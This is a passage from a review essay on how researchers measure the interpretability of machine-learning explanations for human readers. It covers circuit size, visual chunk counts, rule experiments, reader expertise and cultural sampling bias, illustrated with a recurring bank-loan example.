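*DifFRACT* (2026) applies this approach to a model that generates images. It keeps the most influential nodes until they account for 80% of the total influence, like the rule in the ten-attribute example. Across 86 graphs, the median was 310 nodes for features in the image-processing part of the model and 493 for those in the text-processing part. The text graphs were larger because their influence was spread more evenly. The paper calls this "a small interpretable size", but 310 is 44 times Miller's seven. A specialist with a screen and several hours might be able to study such a graph, but the 80% rule doesn't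 guarantee a graph of manageable size, since it would have kept 3,000 nodes if the influence had been spread thinly enough.

Researchers then reduce the number of items further by combining related features into supernodes. *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (2026) uses a language model for this step. It starts with the 50 most influential features, adds the rest in batches of 50, and then merges or drops groups. Heavily pruned graphs have 40 to 80 features, while a less strict threshold leaves about 585. For example, in a graph of how a model finds the capital of the state that contains Dallas, the method might combine the features for neighbouring southern states but keep Texas separate, because Texas matters to the answer.

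Supernodes resemble chunks, but the person reading the graph may not be familiar with their parts. A researcher who has examined twelve features and named them "Texas" may treat them as one item, but a colleague who sees only the label has to either trust the grouping or read all twelve descriptions.

Automated methods mostly judge groups by criteria other than whether people find them familiar. *ADAG* (2026) groups features with similar causes and effects and is designed to avoid combining features that push the output in opposite directions. These are sensible checks on the grouping's faithfulness. The groups in *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* matched or slightly exceeded human ones on two automated measures of interpretability across 15 graphs. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) also uses automatic grouping to reduce the human work of labelling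 supernodes, which addresses limits on researchers' time as much as on their memory.

### Circuit size as a measure of interpretability

A circuit is a part of a network that carries out a particular task. Gao and colleagues at OpenAI use circuit size as their main measure of interpretability. They trained language models on Python code while forcing most of the weights to be zero, leaving only about one in a thousand nonzero in the sparsest models. For each of 20 simple tasks, they looked for the smallest circuit that performed the task to a set standard, using a method that minimises error and circuit size together.

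The score is the average number of edges per circuit, where an edge is a nonzero weight connecting two nodes. Circuits in the sparse models were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models of similar ability. In one task, the model has to close quoted text with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The circuit for this task has only 12 nodes and 9 edges. One neuron detects quotation marks, and another distinguishes single from double ones. A later component copies the type of mark to the position where the quoted text has to end.

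Gao and colleagues call circuit size "only a proxy for interpretability". To find out whether they could understand the circuits, they chose three that looked simple and studied them by hand, spending about one researcher-day on each. One circuit determines how to close a list by averaging a signal for open brackets over the whole text. The researchers predicted that a very long list would dilute the signal and cause a mistake, and it did, even in the full model. This resembles a forward simulation test and is better evidence of understanding than the edge count, but the people who passed the test had worked out the circuit themselves.

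The bracket circuit also shows how much an edge count depends on what researchers include. Gao and colleagues' simplified diagram has 7 nodes and 4 edges, but the circuit's six channels have 283 edges to the rest of the network, and components left out of the description have another 1,217. They say the circuit would probably be difficult to trace without data from the specific task. The diagram is readable partly because its readers already know what the circuit is for.

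*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) examines single weights. It finds that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in such models have their own explanations, and it counts the zeros as trivially interpretable. This is closer to Lipton's decomposability than to simulatability. A researcher might understand each weight separately but be unable to follow thousands of them working together.

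The assumed reader in this work is a specialist who knows the task, has software for exploring the network and can spend a day on one circuit. That is reasonable for research, but an improvement on OpenAI's measure doesn't mean that a loan officer with ten minutes could understand more.

Penalising the model itself, unlike shortening an explanation, can make the model less capable. Gao and colleagues found that setting more weights to zero in a model of a given total size reduced its ability as well as shrinking its circuits. Their sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times more computing power than ordinary models of comparable ability.

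### COGAM: counting visual chunks

A cap on features treats every feature as equally hard to read. Abdul and colleagues designed COGAM to account for how each feature is displayed. It starts from a generalised additive model (GAM), which gives each feature its own curve and adds up the results. In a house-price model, for example, one curve might show how the predicted price changes with the number of rooms.

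COGAM simplifies the GAM by smoothing some curves, replacing others with straight lines and removing the least useful features. It can show a straight-line relationship as a lollipop, a thin bar with a dot at the end that marks the feature's weight. A reader then sees a few curves and a compact chart of lollipops.

To estimate the effort of reading this, Abdul and colleagues divide each curve at the points where it changes direction. A curve that rises, falls and rises again has two such points and therefore three visual chunks. They based this on earlier research in which people took longer to understand graphs with more reversals. The total is

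cognitive load ∝ chunks in curves + α × straight-line graphs + β × lollipops

The researchers estimated α and β from reading times instead of choosing them by intuition. They gave each of 305 people one of 27 explanations with 4, 8 or 12 features, asked them to study and memorise it, and recorded how long they took. If one chunk of a curve has a weight of 1, a straight-line graph has a weight of about 1.8 and a lollipop about 1.2. (The paper gives β as 0.686, apparently because it compares a lollipop with a straight-line graph instead of a chunk.) With these weights, three curves with three chunks each have a load of 9, and replacing two of the curves with lollipops reduces it to about 5.5.

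The calibration gives more support for counting curves than for counting chunks. Reading time rose with the number of curves, but for a given number of curves it fell slightly as the number of chunks increased. Because the explanations had a nearly constant ratio of about 3.4 chunks per curve, Abdul and colleagues merged the two effects into one positive weight per chunk. The data therefore don't show that changes of direction slow people down. The full statistical model, which also included age and accuracy of recall, explained about a third of the variation in the logarithm of reading time. In *Quantifying Visual Properties of GAM Shape Plots* (2024), Kruschel, Bohlen and colleagues examined how such changes of direction, which they call kinks, relate to perceived cognitive load.

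Abdul and colleagues then compared COGAM with a full GAM and a sparse linear model, using a model of house prices with 12 features. People read COGAM's explanation about as quickly as the linear model's and recalled it about as well. They read the full GAM's explanation more slowly and recalled it less well. But when asked how much a change in a feature would alter the price, they answered most accurately with the full GAM, followed by COGAM and then the linear model.

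Participants had to take the recall test from memory but could look at the explanation again for the questions about changes. This probably explains much of the reversal. One participant found the charts "easy to understand when I was looking at them" but struggled to remember them. Others had trouble with the arithmetic that the lollipops required. The bank might therefore choose a simple explanation for an officer who has to remember it and a full GAM for an auditor who can keep it on screen.

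The results also apply only to people who read charts well. Of the 1,858 people who attempted the main study, 398, or about one in five, passed a chart-reading test. Abdul and colleagues conclude that most lay users may not be qualified to interpret such explanations effectively. COGAM's weights are better founded than a borrowed limit of seven or four because they were measured, but they describe unusually good chart readers, and the bank can't assume that a refused applicant is one of them.

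### Incremental XAI: spreading an explanation over time

COGAM still has to fit everything into one explanation. Bo and colleagues point out that people can accumulate knowledge, as physics students do when they learn Newton's mechanics before relativity. Their method, Incremental XAI, first explains typical cases and later how unusual cases differ.

In one example, an AI system predicts house prices. For most houses, the explanation adds $17,000 for each bathroom. Bathrooms in larger houses are more expensive, so the explanation adds an increment of $51,000 per bathroom, for a total of $68,000 each. A reader who already knows the $17,000 figure has to learn only the increment.

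To produce such explanations, the method divides the houses into groups and fits a weighted sum to each. It also penalises differences between the groups, so that as many increments as possible are zero. Ω then depends on both what the reader has already learned and the length of the current explanation.

Bo and colleagues compare this with three alternatives. A global explanation uses the same weights for every house, a subglobal one uses separate weights for each group, and a local one uses separate weights for each house. The table shows the results of their formulas for an explanation with four attributes, two groups and 50 houses. The last column gives their own ratings.

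| Type | Weights to learn | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Global | 4 | Low |
| Subglobal | 8 | Medium |
| Incremental | 5 if only one attribute differs, and at most 8 | Medium |
| Local | 200 | High |

A local explanation would meet a cap of four features, because it gives each house only four weights. But someone who wanted to understand the whole system would have to learn 200 weights. Counting the weights in all the explanations a person will see gives a better estimate of that effort.

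This approach suits a loan officer, who sees many files and can learn the usual rule before the exceptions. It is less useful to an applicant who will read only one letter. It also depends on the reader remembering the first stage and reaching the second. Someone who learned only the typical rule would value each bathroom in a large house at $17,000, a quarter of the correct figure.

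## Do the assumed limits match what people can do?

Methods that penalise size assume that people find shorter explanations easier to use, and usually that every extra rule or feature adds the same amount of effort. Researchers can test these assumptions by changing one property of an explanation at a time and measuring how quickly and accurately people use it. The results so far suggest that length matters, but often less than whether the reader already knows the concepts involved.

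### Rules about aliens

In *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*, Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019) ran six experiments with sets of rules. The researchers wrote the rules by hand, but told participants that a machine learning system had studied some aliens and learned what to recommend to each one. The recommendations were for food in three experiments and medicine in the other three. Under one rule, the system recommends dairy or vegetables if the weather is rainy and the alien is grumpy, or if the alien is calm.

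Participants had no prior knowledge of what the aliens liked to eat, so they had to rely on the rules. Each question was about a different alien, which discouraged participants from carrying over what they had learned from earlier questions. A list on the screen showed which foods belonged to each category, such as bagels, rice and pasta under grains.

Participants did three tasks. In the simulation task, they read facts about an alien and chose a food or drug that fitted the rules. In the verification task, they checked whether a given recommendation followed from the rules. In the counterfactual task, one fact about the alien changed, and they said whether the alien's satisfaction with the recommendation would change.

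One pair of experiments varied the size of the explanation, from two to ten rules and from two to five terms in each outcome. Another pair varied the number of new concepts, from one to five. A new concept is a combination of conditions that recurs in the rules, sometimes with its own name. For example, in *How do Humans Understand Explanations from Machine Learning Systems?* (Narayanan, Chen and colleagues, 2018), which reports an earlier version of the study with only the verification task, an alien counts as "windy" if it is coughing or checking the news. The last pair varied how often each condition appeared in the rules, from two to five times.

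The table shows how much time each change added to correct answers in the 2019 study. The ranges cover the food and medicine experiments.

| Change to the explanation | Extra time per question (seconds) |
|---|---|
| One more rule | 1.0 to 1.2 |
| One more term in each outcome | 1.6 to 2.4 |
| One more new concept | 5.9 to 6.0 |
| Naming the concepts instead of writing them out | 7.9 to 13 |
| One more appearance of each condition | 0.9 to 1.9 |

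Going from two rules to ten added eight or nine seconds, while going from one new concept to five added about 24 seconds. After a correction for the number of tests, the effects of new concepts and of naming them were statistically significant for both food and medicine. The effects of extra rules and terms were significant for only one of the two, and the effect of repetition was significant for neither.

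Lage and colleagues did not test why new concepts were so much harder for readers than repeated conditions, but the experiment's design suggests a reason. When a condition such as "rainy" appears in more rules, the reader has more places to look, but already knows whether it is raining. The researchers also printed conditions in blue, which made them easy to find. To use a new concept, the reader has to work out whether it applies to this alien, remember the answer and use it in another rule. Participants needed every new concept to answer correctly, but could skip most of the extra rules. In cognitive load theory's terms, new concepts added elements that readers had to consider together, and extra rules mostly didn't.

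Lage and colleagues were surprised that naming concepts slowed participants down. They had expected names to help, because a name replaces a long clause with one word, but participants were faster with a few long rules than with more, simpler ones. They suggest that definitions may have made the rules harder to scan, or that people could resolve a written-out concept in one line instead of two. They also ask whether familiarity matters, and it probably does. They call these concepts "cognitive chunks", but a chunk in Miller's sense is something the reader already knows, and participants did not know beforehand what made an alien "windy". They cite a 2016 study by Schmid and colleagues in which intermediate concepts that people recognised sometimes made simulation faster.

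If several of the bank's rules concern applicants with little credit history, the bank could call this a "thin credit file" in reports for loan officers, who already know the term. In a letter to an applicant, it may be better to write the condition out each time, even if that makes the letter longer.

A complexity penalty based on these reading times would be five or six times as large for a new concept as for a rule, and very small for repetition. Lage and colleagues point out that researchers who build rule sets have instead tried to stop rules from overlapping. This amounts to minimising repetition, the one property that did not reliably hurt performance in these experiments.

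None of the changes had a significant effect on accuracy. Participants knew to put accuracy before speed, so they probably handled harder explanations by taking longer. In pilot studies, a time limit or a request to answer quickly led to far more mistakes. So an applicant with a month to appeal may understand a set of rules that an officer with a queue of customers would misread.

The type of question affected accuracy more than the explanation did. People made more mistakes on the counterfactual task than on simulation, and in the experiments on explanation size they took 14 to 21 seconds longer to do it. Lage and colleagues suggest that people first simulate the original case and then work out the effect of the change. If so, a refused applicant who wants to know what would have changed the decision has a harder task than an officer who only wants to confirm it, even when both have the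 same rules.

These experiments give no support to a cap of four or seven rules. Accuracy showed no clear trend between two rules and ten. But the rules stayed on the screen, so people didn't have to memorise them, and the statistical analysis assumed that each extra rule adds the same amount of time. It would have missed a sudden jump after the fourth or seventh. The experiments also say nothing about explanations in other forms. (A later section describes an experiment that compared rules with weighted features.)

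### When longer explanations help

Longer explanations can make people less accurate as well as slower. In a 2017 study that Lage and colleagues summarise, Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues varied the size of an explanation of house prices and whether people could see how the model worked. People predicted the model's output less accurately when the explanation was longer, or when the model was a black box, even after they had seen many examples. This is good evidence for showing people a small model if they need to predict what it will do.

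For other purposes, a longer explanation can be better. Lage and colleagues cite work by Allahyari and Lavesson (2011) and by Elomaa in which larger models were sometimes more interpretable. They also describe a 2013 study in which Kulesza and colleagues varied how accurate a recommendation system's explanations were (soundness) and how much of the system they covered (completeness). Completeness was important for helping people form an accurate picture of the system. Similarly, Abdul and colleagues found that participants answered questions about changes in house prices most accurately with the fullest explanation.

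Detail can also persuade people without informing them. Bussone and colleagues found in 2015 that overly detailed explanations from medical decision software increased users' trust but made them rely on the software too much. Short explanations, or none, prevented this over-reliance but reduced trust. A bank that tested only whether its officers trusted a report would therefore tend to favour longer reports, whether or not they helped officers notice errors.

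Layout matters too. According to Lage and colleagues, people judging credit applications in a 2011 study by Huysmans and colleagues preferred decision tables to the other formats tested and answered more accurately with them. A count of rules or features would not predict this, because the same rules can appear in a table, a tree or a list.

### Algorithms that are available, compact and aligned

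People can sometimes predict the output of a model that nobody could simulate step by step. *People Can Accurately Predict Behavior of Complex Algorithms* (Popowski, Vasconcelos and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a neural network that distinguishes cats from dogs. Its calculations are far too long to follow, but anyone who can tell a cat from a dog can usually predict its answer.

One proposal is that people can predict an algorithm if and only if it is available, compact and aligned. It is available if its underlying concept comes easily to mind, compact if people can treat what it does as one concept, and aligned if the person and the algorithm apply this concept in the same way. Ranking posts by number of likes meets all three conditions. Ranking them by the percentage of their punctuation marks that are commas is compact and aligned but not available, because few people would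 think of it.

Popowski and colleagues tested this on 1,250 people in the United States, about 50 for each of 25 algorithms that rank social media posts. Participants saw a collection of political posts, with some that their algorithm ranked very high at the top and some that it ranked very low at the bottom. Nobody told them how the algorithm worked. They then practised guessing which of two new posts it would rank higher, with feedback, and finally guessed without feedback.

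On average, participants were right 85% of the time for algorithms that met all three conditions and 54% of the time for the others. Guessing would give 50%. The two groups didn't overlap, as participants were right 79.6% of the time for the hardest algorithm that met all the conditions and 61.6% for the easiest of the others. Meeting only one or two of the conditions had no significant benefit.

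Computational complexity was a poor guide to these results. Two of the predictable algorithms used the language model GPT-4o, one to rate how well each post was written and the other to rate how factual it seemed. Among the unpredictable ones was a simple count of first-person pronouns. Another unpredictable algorithm used only three numbers that appeared on every post:

score = (likes − 20 × retweets) ÷ views

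This formula would satisfy a cap of three features, and anyone could calculate it by hand. But it matches no familiar concept, so people couldn't discover it from examples.

The bank, however, could tell its readers the formula. Participants who worked out an algorithm's exact rule then predicted its rankings with 97.5% accuracy, so the difficulty was mostly in finding the rule. The experiment therefore shows what people can learn by watching a system, and probably underestimates how well they would do with an explanation. For example, one sentence about commas might be enough to make the comma algorithm predictable.

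The alignment condition also nearly guarantees the result, because a person who recognises the right concept and applies it as the algorithm does must predict correctly. The researchers produced some of the unaligned algorithms by adding random noise to the rankings, which lowers the accuracy that even a perfectly informed person could achieve. How often people recognised a concept without help is more informative. Of the 133 participants who described their algorithm mostly or entirely correctly, 125 had an algorithm that met all three conditions.

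Many of the others relied on familiar ideas. Even when likes, views and other signs of engagement did not affect the ranking, 44% of participants thought they did. A bank's applicants might likewise assume that income decided their case because they expect banks to consider it. Popowski and colleagues also found that people with uncertain theories tended to add features without saying how these combined, which made the theories hard to disprove.

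Some participants predicted well for the wrong reasons. One ranked shorter posts higher and got 87% right, although the algorithm was the formula above. For the algorithm based on likes, ranking the posts by replies, retweets or views would have given the same answer for every pair the researchers compared, so someone who believed that it counted replies could have got a perfect score. About 8% of all participants had at least 80% accuracy but gave a description that matched the algorithm weakly or not at all.

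These participants passed a forward simulation test while believing a false account, as a reader of Rudin's race-based explanation could. To expose such errors, researchers need cases in which the true and false accounts lead to different predictions. If a reader thinks the bank's model uses zip codes when it uses income, a rich applicant from a poor area would be a good test. Researchers can also ask readers to describe the rule, as Popowski and colleagues did.

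The conditions are harder to apply outside the experiment. The researchers classified each algorithm as meeting or failing each condition, but they accept that real algorithms lie on a spectrum and that there is no set number of features at which an algorithm stops being compact. Whether it is compact also depends on the audience. A doctor may recognise a set of symptoms as one disease where a patient sees only a list. People who can predict what a system normally does may still be unable to predict its errors. Popowski and colleagues say that predicting errors often requires some knowledge of how the system works inside.

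### Choosing between equally good solutions

Two explanations or plans of the same size can also differ in how easy they seem. Suppose a hospital has two nurses, one with ten free hours and one with seven, and five patients who need 6, 4, 3, 3 and 1 hours of care. Both of these plans use every hour:

| Plan | Nurse with 10 hours | Nurse with 7 hours |
|---|---|---|
| A | 6 + 4 | 3 + 3 + 1 |
| B | 6 + 3 + 1 | 4 + 3 |

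Plan A follows a simple procedure that starts with the nurse who has the most time, gives her the largest case that fits, then the next largest, and moves to the other nurse when nothing more fits. Computer scientists call this greedy because each step takes the biggest gain available. Plan B is equally good but doesn't follow this procedure.

Pegler, Jäkel and colleagues (2026), in *Unpacking Interpretability*, used slightly larger problems of this kind, with seven to nine items to pack into four to six bins. After solving some problems, participants saw pairs of equally good solutions and said which was easier to understand. The researchers refined their measures on 73 people, then registered their predictions before testing another 73, all living in the United States or Britain.

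Participants preferred solutions that were close to the greedy one, showed bins and items in order of size, and had simple bins, such as nearly full or nearly empty bins with few items. The table gives the effect of making one solution one standard deviation more complex than the other, a typical difference between the pairs.

| Way in which the solution is more complex | Fall in the odds of choosing it |
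|---|---|
| Bins and items further out of order | 31% |
| Further from the greedy solution | 27% |
| More complicated bins | 21% |

The effects are modest. If two solutions were equal on all the measures, the one on the right had an estimated 45% chance of being chosen, because people slightly favoured the left. Making the right-hand solution more disordered by one standard deviation lowered that chance by about nine percentage points. Together, the measures explained about 8% of the variation in people's choices. Most participants chose consistently when the researchers checked, so properties the study didn't measure probably matter too.

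The result about order is still useful, because a designer can sort items without changing the solution or leaving anything out. The bank could list an applicant's debts, income and other attributes by their effect on the score instead of alphabetically. Both lists contain the same number of attributes, so a cap on that number would allow both or neither.

But Pegler and colleagues measured which solution people thought was easier, and didn't test whether they could use it better. Some participants may have chosen the tidier picture. The researchers suggest that future experiments ask people to find errors in a solution or adapt it when the requirements change. Such tests are worth doing, since Hase and Bansal found that readers' ratings of explanations did not predict whether the readers would answer correctly.

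The best predictor of understanding so far seems to be how well an explanation fits concepts and procedures the reader already has. This would explain why new concepts slowed people down in the alien experiments, why familiar concepts worked well in the social media study, and why people preferred greedy solutions. The evidence is indirect, because the three studies measured time, accuracy and preference respectively, and only Lage and colleagues compared new concepts with length. Fit is also a less convenient predictor than length, because a computer can count rules, but a designer has to know something about the reader to tell which concepts are familiar.

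### Numeracy, expertise and the enjoyment of thinking

Readers can differ in how much sense they make of the same explanation. Gleaves, Schwartz and Broniatowski (2020), in *The Role of Individual User Differences in Interpretable and Explainable Machine Learning*, expected three traits to help: numeracy (skill with numbers), expertise in data science, and need for cognition (enjoyment of effortful thinking).

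The researchers recruited 86 people, including data scientists and specialists in subjects such as botany and the study of conflict. Each tried software that builds machine learning models automatically, then rated it in a long questionnaire. Only half completed a test, and the main analysis includes 38 people.

The researchers measured numeracy with problems such as how many sixes to expect in 70 throws of a loaded die on which a six is twice as likely as each of the other numbers. (The answer is 20.) They also tested cognitive reflection, the tendency to check an intuitive answer. The test's best-known question asks how much a ball costs if a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. The answer is 5 cents, but many people first think of 10. Participants rated their own expertise in data science.

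People's scores for numeracy and cognitive reflection were correlated, so Gleaves and colleagues combined them into one factor. It was the only trait factor that predicted how well people felt they could make sense of the software's results. Self-rated data science expertise and self-rated numeracy formed a second factor, and need for cognition belonged to a third, along with traits such as extraversion. Neither of these factors predicted interpretability. The analysis therefore doesn't support the paper's discussion section, which groups need for cognition with numeracy as a trait that should help.

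The study is too small to show that expertise or enjoyment of thinking makes no difference, and Gleaves and colleagues point out that self-rated expertise may reflect confidence more than skill. The numeracy result is plausible, because someone who finds percentages difficult will struggle with most explanations of a loan score. But participants rated their own understanding and nobody checked it, so numerate people may have understood the results better or only felt more comfortable with them.

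Gleaves and colleagues asked separately whether people could make sense of the results and whether they could explain how the software had produced them. The answers were weakly correlated (0.33), and none of the traits predicted the ability to explain how the software worked. A loan officer may know what a score of 580 means for an applicant without knowing how the model produced it, while a developer may understand the model but not what the score means for the applicant. A single rating that combines both kinds of understanding could miss such differences.

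### Readers with and without an AI background

Expertise can also make people overestimate what an explanation tells them. *The Who in XAI* (Ehsan, Passi and colleagues, 2021) compared 96 undergraduates taking an AI course with 83 people from an online labour platform who had no knowledge of programming or AI. All were American residents aged 25 or under, and the groups had similar levels of education.

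Participants imagined being stranded on another planet and depending on robots to fetch food across a field of rolling boulders and a river of lava. They watched three robots take the same actions. One gave reasons in plain English, for instance that it was waiting for a gap between the boulders. Another only announced each action, such as "I will stand still." The third displayed five unlabelled numbers. These were Q-values, the control program's estimates of how good each possible action would be. They show which action the program rates highest, but not why.

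Participants then ranked the robots on five qualities, including how understandable and how intelligent they seemed. Both groups ranked the robot that gave reasons first overall, but they disagreed more about the other two. Compared with participants without an AI background, AI students had about twice the odds of ranking the robot with numbers higher, and almost nine times the odds of ranking it higher for understandability. Both groups still found that robot the least understandable of the three.

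AI students nevertheless rated the robot with numbers as more intelligent than the one that announced its actions. In their written comments, some took the numbers as evidence of logic or a formula. Others expected to use them to find faults, although most couldn't say what the numbers meant. One student said that if they understood the numbers, these would be the most useful output for debugging. A few did work out that the robot was choosing the action with the highest number.

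Some people without an AI background also thought the numbers were a sign of intelligence, but for a different reason. One participant said the robot must be intelligent because its output was impossible to understand. This group also found more value than the researchers expected in the robot that announced its actions, because they could check that it did what it said.

The study measured impressions and did not test what anyone had learned. The students were also early in their training, and experienced engineers might be more sceptical of unlabelled numbers. But the result is a good reason not to let a bank's developers judge whether an explanation is clear enough. Developers might approve a report full of figures because it looks like something they could analyse, and applicants might accept it because it looks too sophisticated to question, even if neither group understood the decision.

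Training can also change how people interpret a number they do understand. Ehsan and colleagues describe fieldwork by Passi and Jackson (2018), who watched data scientists and business analysts work with the same accuracy score. The analysts used it to judge whether the system was good or bad, while the data scientists wanted to know what kinds of errors the system made. If the bank's model is 90% accurate, a manager may be satisfied, but a data scientist will ask whether the other 10% are mostly good customers it refused or bad risks it accepted.

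### Who took part in the experiments

Since readers differ, it matters which readers researchers have tested. Peters and Carman (2024), in *Cultural Bias in Explainable AI Research*, reviewed 206 papers, published between 2012 and mid-2022, that reported studies of how people respond to explanations of AI. Of these, 99 didn't say what country or region their participants came from. The other 107 papers divide as follows:

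| Participants | Papers |
|---|---|
| Only from Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic countries | 87 |
| Only from other countries | 9 |
| From both | 11 |

Psychologists call the first group of countries WEIRD, after the initials. About 12% of the world's population lives in these countries. The United States alone appeared in 53 of the 107 papers.

The 87 papers that tested only people from WEIRD countries are 81% of those that reported a country. Their share of all 206 papers could be anywhere from 42%, if every paper that didn't report a country had a mixed sample, to 90%, if none did.

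Peters and Carman classified 75 of the 107 papers as making at least one claim that wasn't restricted to the participants or their population, such as one about what "users" prefer. Of those 75, 63 had tested only people from WEIRD countries. Papers with broader claims did not have more diverse samples. One broad claim was enough to count, so some of the 75 may have worded their other claims more carefully. It is more telling that 193 of the 206 papers gave no sign that the researchers had considered whether culture might affect their results.

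The results may still hold for people in other countries. People everywhere probably take longer to read ten rules than two, for instance. Peters and Carman acknowledge that a researcher may have good reason to think culture makes no difference to a particular finding, but they argue that researchers who generalise should state and defend that assumption, and hardly any did.

Some findings seem more likely than others to vary across cultures. Peters and Carman cite a 2014 study by Klein and colleagues in which American participants preferred simpler explanations of unclear situations, while Malaysian participants preferred more detailed ones. In other studies they cite, Korean participants wanted more context than Americans when explaining behaviour, and East Asian participants tended to sort objects by similarity, while Western participants used rules. If these differences extend to explanations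 of AI, a short list of rules might suit an American applicant better than a Malaysian one. But the psychologists were mostly studying explanations of human behaviour, and none of the 206 papers tested whether people who prefer to explain behaviour by circumstances also want different explanations from AI.

Country is also a rough substitute for culture. People within a country differ, and a migrant may have more in common with readers in the country they left than with those where they now live. Peters and Carman use country because most papers reported nothing better. They also reviewed only papers in English, so they may have missed studies of Chinese readers published in Chinese.

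The experiments on length and form drew on similarly narrow groups of people. About 93% of the participants in Lage and colleagues' analysis came from the United States or Canada, and more than 60% had a university degree. Popowski and colleagues recruited only native English speakers in the United States. The results may hold elsewhere, but we can't tell from these studies.

For the bank, the people researchers excluded may matter even more than the countries they left out. Lage and colleagues recruited 900 people but analysed only 367, mainly because the others failed the practice questions. Many of those excluded had probably rushed to collect their payment, as the researchers believed, but some may have found the rules too hard. The reported times and accuracy therefore describe people who could already use such rules reasonably well, while the bank's letter would also go to applicants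 who couldn't.

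## How can a definition of interpretability state who its reader is?

If readers differ this much, a claim that a model is interpretable should describe the reader. *GFGE* defines interpretability as the degree to which "an observer" can derive a meaningful understanding from something such as a model, and adds that what counts as meaningful depends on the person's task and background knowledge. But this is a working definition, not a measurement scale, so a bank that adopted it would still have to describe the observer. Researchers have proposed several ways to do so, from a form that authors fill in to a set of mathematical conditions on the model.

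### Explainability Fact Sheets

*Explainability Fact Sheets* (Sokol and Flach, 2020) proposes that every explanation method come with a standard description. The template has 36 entries in five groups: functional (what the method works on), operational (how people use it), usability (what makes its explanations easy to follow), safety, and validation.

In several entries about the reader, authors state the intended audience, the explanation's purpose, and whether the audience needs to know about machine learning or the subject of the data. They also state whether the method can adjust an explanation's complexity or adapt it to a particular person, how the method keeps explanations short, and whether anyone has tested the method on people.

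Sokol and Flach filled in a sheet for LIME, the method that explains one output at a time with a short weighted sum of features. For tables of data, such as loan applications, their answers include the following:

| Entry | Answer for LIME |
|---|---|
| Audience | People who know the general subject of the data. They need no knowledge of machine learning |
| Function | Making a prediction more transparent. With enough background knowledge, people can also use it to find faults in a model |
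| Complexity | Not directly adjustable, except by changing how the features appear, for example by grouping ages into ranges |
| Personalisation | None |
| Parsimony | A feature selection step shortens the explanation |
| User studies | Three, in which people chose the better of two classifiers, improved a model's features and described a classifier's irregularities |

LIME has no separate settings for a bank's applicants and its auditors, and an applicant who doesn't know what "credit utilisation" means will struggle to understand an explanation that mentions it.

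But the answers are vague about quantities. The entry on parsimony omits how many features remain, and the sheet gives no evidence that people who know nothing about machine learning can read LIME's charts correctly. That isn't safe to assume, since only about one in five people who attempted Abdul and colleagues' main study passed its chart-reading test. Sokol and Flach suggest reporting how much computation an explanation takes by giving the average time to generate it, along with the computer's processor and memory. They have no matching entry for the reader's time and memory, although they mention under "audience" that a system might adapt to a person's cognitive capacity.

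The fact sheets are also self-reported. Authors can fill in as much or as little as they like, and others can correct the sheets online. Sokol and Flach avoided calling the sheets a standard because they feared that an enforced format would discourage researchers. A fact sheet makes an assumption about the reader explicit with little effort, but somebody else has to check whether the assumption is true.

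### TIP: a reader who improves

One way to find out is to check whether the reader does better after receiving the explanation. Dhurandhar, Iyengar and colleagues (2018), in *TIP*, make this the definition. They define interpretability relative to a "target model", which can be a person or a simple learning algorithm. A procedure is δ-interpretable (δ is the Greek letter delta) if it gives the target information that reduces its error enough:

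error afterwards ≤ δ × error before

Here "error" means the target's expected error on a chosen range of cases.

Suppose the bank's officers use a scorecard that adds up points for five attributes and is wrong about 20% of applicants. Developers use the bank's complex model to choose better weights, and the new scorecard is wrong about 15%. The procedure is 0.75-interpretable relative to scorecards of this kind, because 15/20 = 0.75. A smaller δ means a larger improvement, so an error rate of 10% would give a δ of 0.5. If the error rate rose to 22%, δ would be 1.1. Dhurandhar and colleagues compare a procedure with a δ above 1 to a teacher whose student understands the lessons but does worse because of them.

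The target must also stay in the same hypothesis class, the set of functions it can represent. The scorecard can change its weights or use different attributes, but it can't learn that debt matters only for applicants who rent. Without this condition, the developers could replace the scorecard with the complex model, which would reduce the error without making anything simpler. In a medical example, the complex model predicts patients' costs from 264 groups of diagnoses, and the target is a linear model with only 32 groups. This target couldn't use information about how diagnoses interact, because a linear model can't represent interactions.

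Dhurandhar and colleagues argue that if an observer can't communicate with the target, a change in the target's performance is the only sign that information got through. A parent can judge a teacher the same way, by comparing a child's results before and after the lessons. The definition also makes the reader's purpose explicit, because someone has to choose how to measure performance and which cases count. In one of their examples, a semiconductor engineer used a list of rules from a complex model to improve a manufacturing process, and the measure was the yield of silicon wafers.

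However, doing a task better is different from understanding a model. The 15% in the loan example is the scorecard's error in judging applicants. It doesn't measure whether anyone can predict what the complex model will do. The general version of the definition doesn't require a complex model, so a procedure that gave the scorecard's developers more repayment records could count as interpretable even though it explained nothing. Dhurandhar and colleagues also give a narrower version, in which the information must come from a complex model.

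Researchers could fix this by asking readers to predict the complex model's outputs as the task. TIP would then use the same two accuracies as the utility score of Barez and colleagues, but it would take the ratio of the error rates instead of the difference. A reader whose error fell from 20% to 15% would have a δ of 0.75 and a utility of 0.05. An expert whose error fell from 4% to 3% would have the same δ but a utility of 0.01.

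### What is lost when an algorithm represents the person

Dhurandhar and colleagues suggest that simple models could serve as "lower bounds on human complexity". They seem to mean that a person can use at least as much information as a linear model can. This would be convenient, because researchers can retrain a linear model in seconds.

That isn't true of every kind of information. One of their own methods uses the complex model's confidence in each training example to decide how much weight the simple model should give it. An algorithm can learn from ten thousand such weights, but a loan officer can't. Unlike the algorithm, the officer can also get tired, misread a word or overlook a deduction on the third page. But the officer can learn from a sentence such as "be careful with thin credit files", which a linear model can't use.

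The condition about hypothesis classes is also hard to apply to people. A linear model remains linear whatever it learns, but an explanation can teach a person a new kind of rule. Nobody can list the functions a loan officer can represent or check whether an explanation has changed that list.

In many cases, the improved algorithm still needs a human reader. Dhurandhar and colleagues used a complex model of how pleasant odours are to improve a sparse linear model. The linear model's five most important features gave experts ideas for further laboratory experiments. This is a better reason to call the linear model interpretable than its lower error, because it concerns what people did with the model.

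### A score based on what people already know

Lalor and Guo (2022), in *Measuring algorithmic interpretability*, represent readers by what they know. Drawing on cognitive load theory, they define a user group as people who share the same schemas (familiar patterns), such as knowing how to add or take an average.

Their method starts with a flow chart of the algorithm. It replaces any part that the group already knows with a single operation, so experts get a smaller chart than beginners. For each operation that remains, it counts the elements a person has to consider together: the operation itself, the operations that feed directly into it, and any conditions that apply. The score for the whole algorithm is

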